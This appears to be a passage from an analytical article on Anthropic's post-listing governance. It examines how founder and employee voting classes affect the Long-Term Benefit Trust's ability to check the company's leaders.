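The trust now looks less protected from the founders. Under the 2024 charter that AI Lab Watch described, six of the seven founders had to agree to a change by separate blocs if they held equal stakes. Their stakes are now almost equal, at between 241 million and 245 million shares each, and probably were before the listing too. Founder LLC normally acts on the votes of four founders. Unless it requires a higher majority to change the trust, the number of founders who must agree has dropped from six to four, and the number needed to block a change has risen from two to four.

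The founders also need agreement from a different group than before. The Series A investors and the other preferred investors each had a voting bloc, and neither group answered to Anthropic's executives. If Mowshowitz is right, employees, who do answer to the executives, have replaced those investors.

Employees may still be a better check than the investors were. They see the company's safety work directly, and many joined because of its mission. If the executives tried to remove the trustees over a dispute about a dangerous model, employees would be well placed to judge who was right, and their refusal to support the removal would block it.

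But employees also own stock or options. An employee with $2 million of stock would lose $200,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%. Many would also be inclined to trust the founders, much as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. If the founders told Anthropic's employees that the trustees had misunderstood the technology, a majority might well agree without any pressure.

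### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by arguing that it should be able to put its mission ahead of the next quarter's profit. The filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of the public benefit. Because investors could object to such decisions, Anthropic has a good reason to keep them from replacing the directors when it makes one.

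In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave the example of Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, but his price was so far above its estimated value that refusing would have violated their duty to stockholders. A public benefit corporation's directors can weigh other interests. At Anthropic, the founders' votes would also make it hard for a bidder to bypass the directors and appeal to stockholders.

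This is a strong argument against control by investors but a weaker one for control by these seven people. In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it wanted directors with "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and the public interest when it mattered. The founders' incentives have not changed in that respect. They own about 9% of Anthropic, several of them run it, and they make the training and release decisions that the trust is supposed to check.

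Popular AI objects that the plan concentrates authority in a small group whose views on safety, access and acceptable use could shape Claude for years. According to UA.News, Anthropic itself warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual co-founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, Boston 25 News reports. This pledge and the founders' promise to give away most of their wealth make it less likely that the founders would override the trust to get richer. The two commitments do little to prevent an override in the more probable case, where the founders sincerely believe the trustees are wrong. Founders who plan to give away their fortunes may even think that a higher share price will do more good.

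Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead the American companies to reconsider their own restrictions. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and have not faced a comparable test.

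On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. The Class F share makes that promise easier to keep, because investors cannot vote him out for keeping it. If he and three other founders broke the promise, the trustees could respond only through the directors they elect, and the founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

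How much protection the employees would give depends on the details of Class E. If voting is open, employees will know that the chief executive can dismiss them for how they vote. If they also lose their Class E stock when they leave, executives could change the result by changing who works there, and staff who resigned in protest would lose their votes. A secret ballot and a rule that fixed the list of voters before a dispute began would remove most of this risk with very little burden on the company.
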